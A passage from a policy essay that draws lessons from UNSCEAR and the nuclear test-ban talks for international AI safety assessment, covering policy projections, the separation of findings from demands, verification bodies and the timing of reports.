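The first lesson is that assessors should publish projections for different choices governments might make. The UN experts estimated doses for different levels of future testing and different dates on which it might stop. Bengio and colleagues also describe futures in which AI progress slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates by 2030, but in their summary these depend on factors such as shortages of data and energy, or AI speeding up its own development. Negotiators also need to know what would change if they required independent testing before release, or delayed the most capable models by a year. Assessors should label each projection so that readers can tell which one represents current practice.

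Assessors should also keep findings separate from demands. The UN's AI panel has not always done this, even though its mandate is non-prescriptive. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and that AI agents are "a step change that demands action". Both may be good advice, but a government that opposes regulation could quote them to argue that the panel had exceeded its mandate. In 1958 UNSCEAR avoided this charge by describing a benefit and leaving the decision to governments. The AI panel could similarly estimate how much a legal duty would reduce a particular harm, or report that the effect is unknown.

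Finally, governments will probably need a separate body for verification. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five arrangements for controlling dangerous technologies and concluded that verification was essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance partly because inspectors might have learned commercial secrets, a worry that AI companies are likely to share.

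The test-ban talks showed why inspectors should not also be assessors. Revising the Conference of Experts' estimates looked like going back on a bargain, whereas UNSCEAR was free to correct its own estimates. Britain risks combining these roles in the AI Security Institute, which helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and it is offering to evaluate companies' models. Its expertise is valuable, but other governments may doubt its neutrality, although *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker.

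### Whether an assessment would come too late

The strongest objection to using UNSCEAR as a model is its slowness. The Committee took 29 months to produce its report, and the treaty came five years after that. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, those tasks will be about 18 to 150 times as long after 29 months. A report on that schedule would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late.

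AI assessors already work faster than UNSCEAR did. The UN panel published its report about three months after it first met, and the United Nations has promised regular assessments and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Part of this speed comes from summarising existing research and not needing governments to approve the text. UNSCEAR spent much of its time collecting measurements and reaching an agreement that the nuclear powers would accept. A faster report without such an agreement is more up to date but easier for governments to ignore. The panel could publish quickly, and governments could endorse a few of its findings later, for example in the Manchester Compact.

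Some findings also outlast the measurements behind them, as UNSCEAR's conclusion about the benefit to health outlasted its dose estimates. For AI, a test score may be out of date within months, while the finding that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous systems could remain true for several generations of models. Assessors would have to keep checking that finding, since a technical advance could overturn it.

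The five years between the report and the treaty are a weaker part of the objection, because the three powers spent them arguing about inspections, which a faster report would not have settled. They also stopped testing voluntarily within three months of the report's publication. Governments and AI companies could likewise agree to a temporary pause or a common safety test while they negotiate something more permanent. The 1958 pause lasted less than three years, but even a pause that short could matter a great deal for AI if governments used it to work out how to check on one another.
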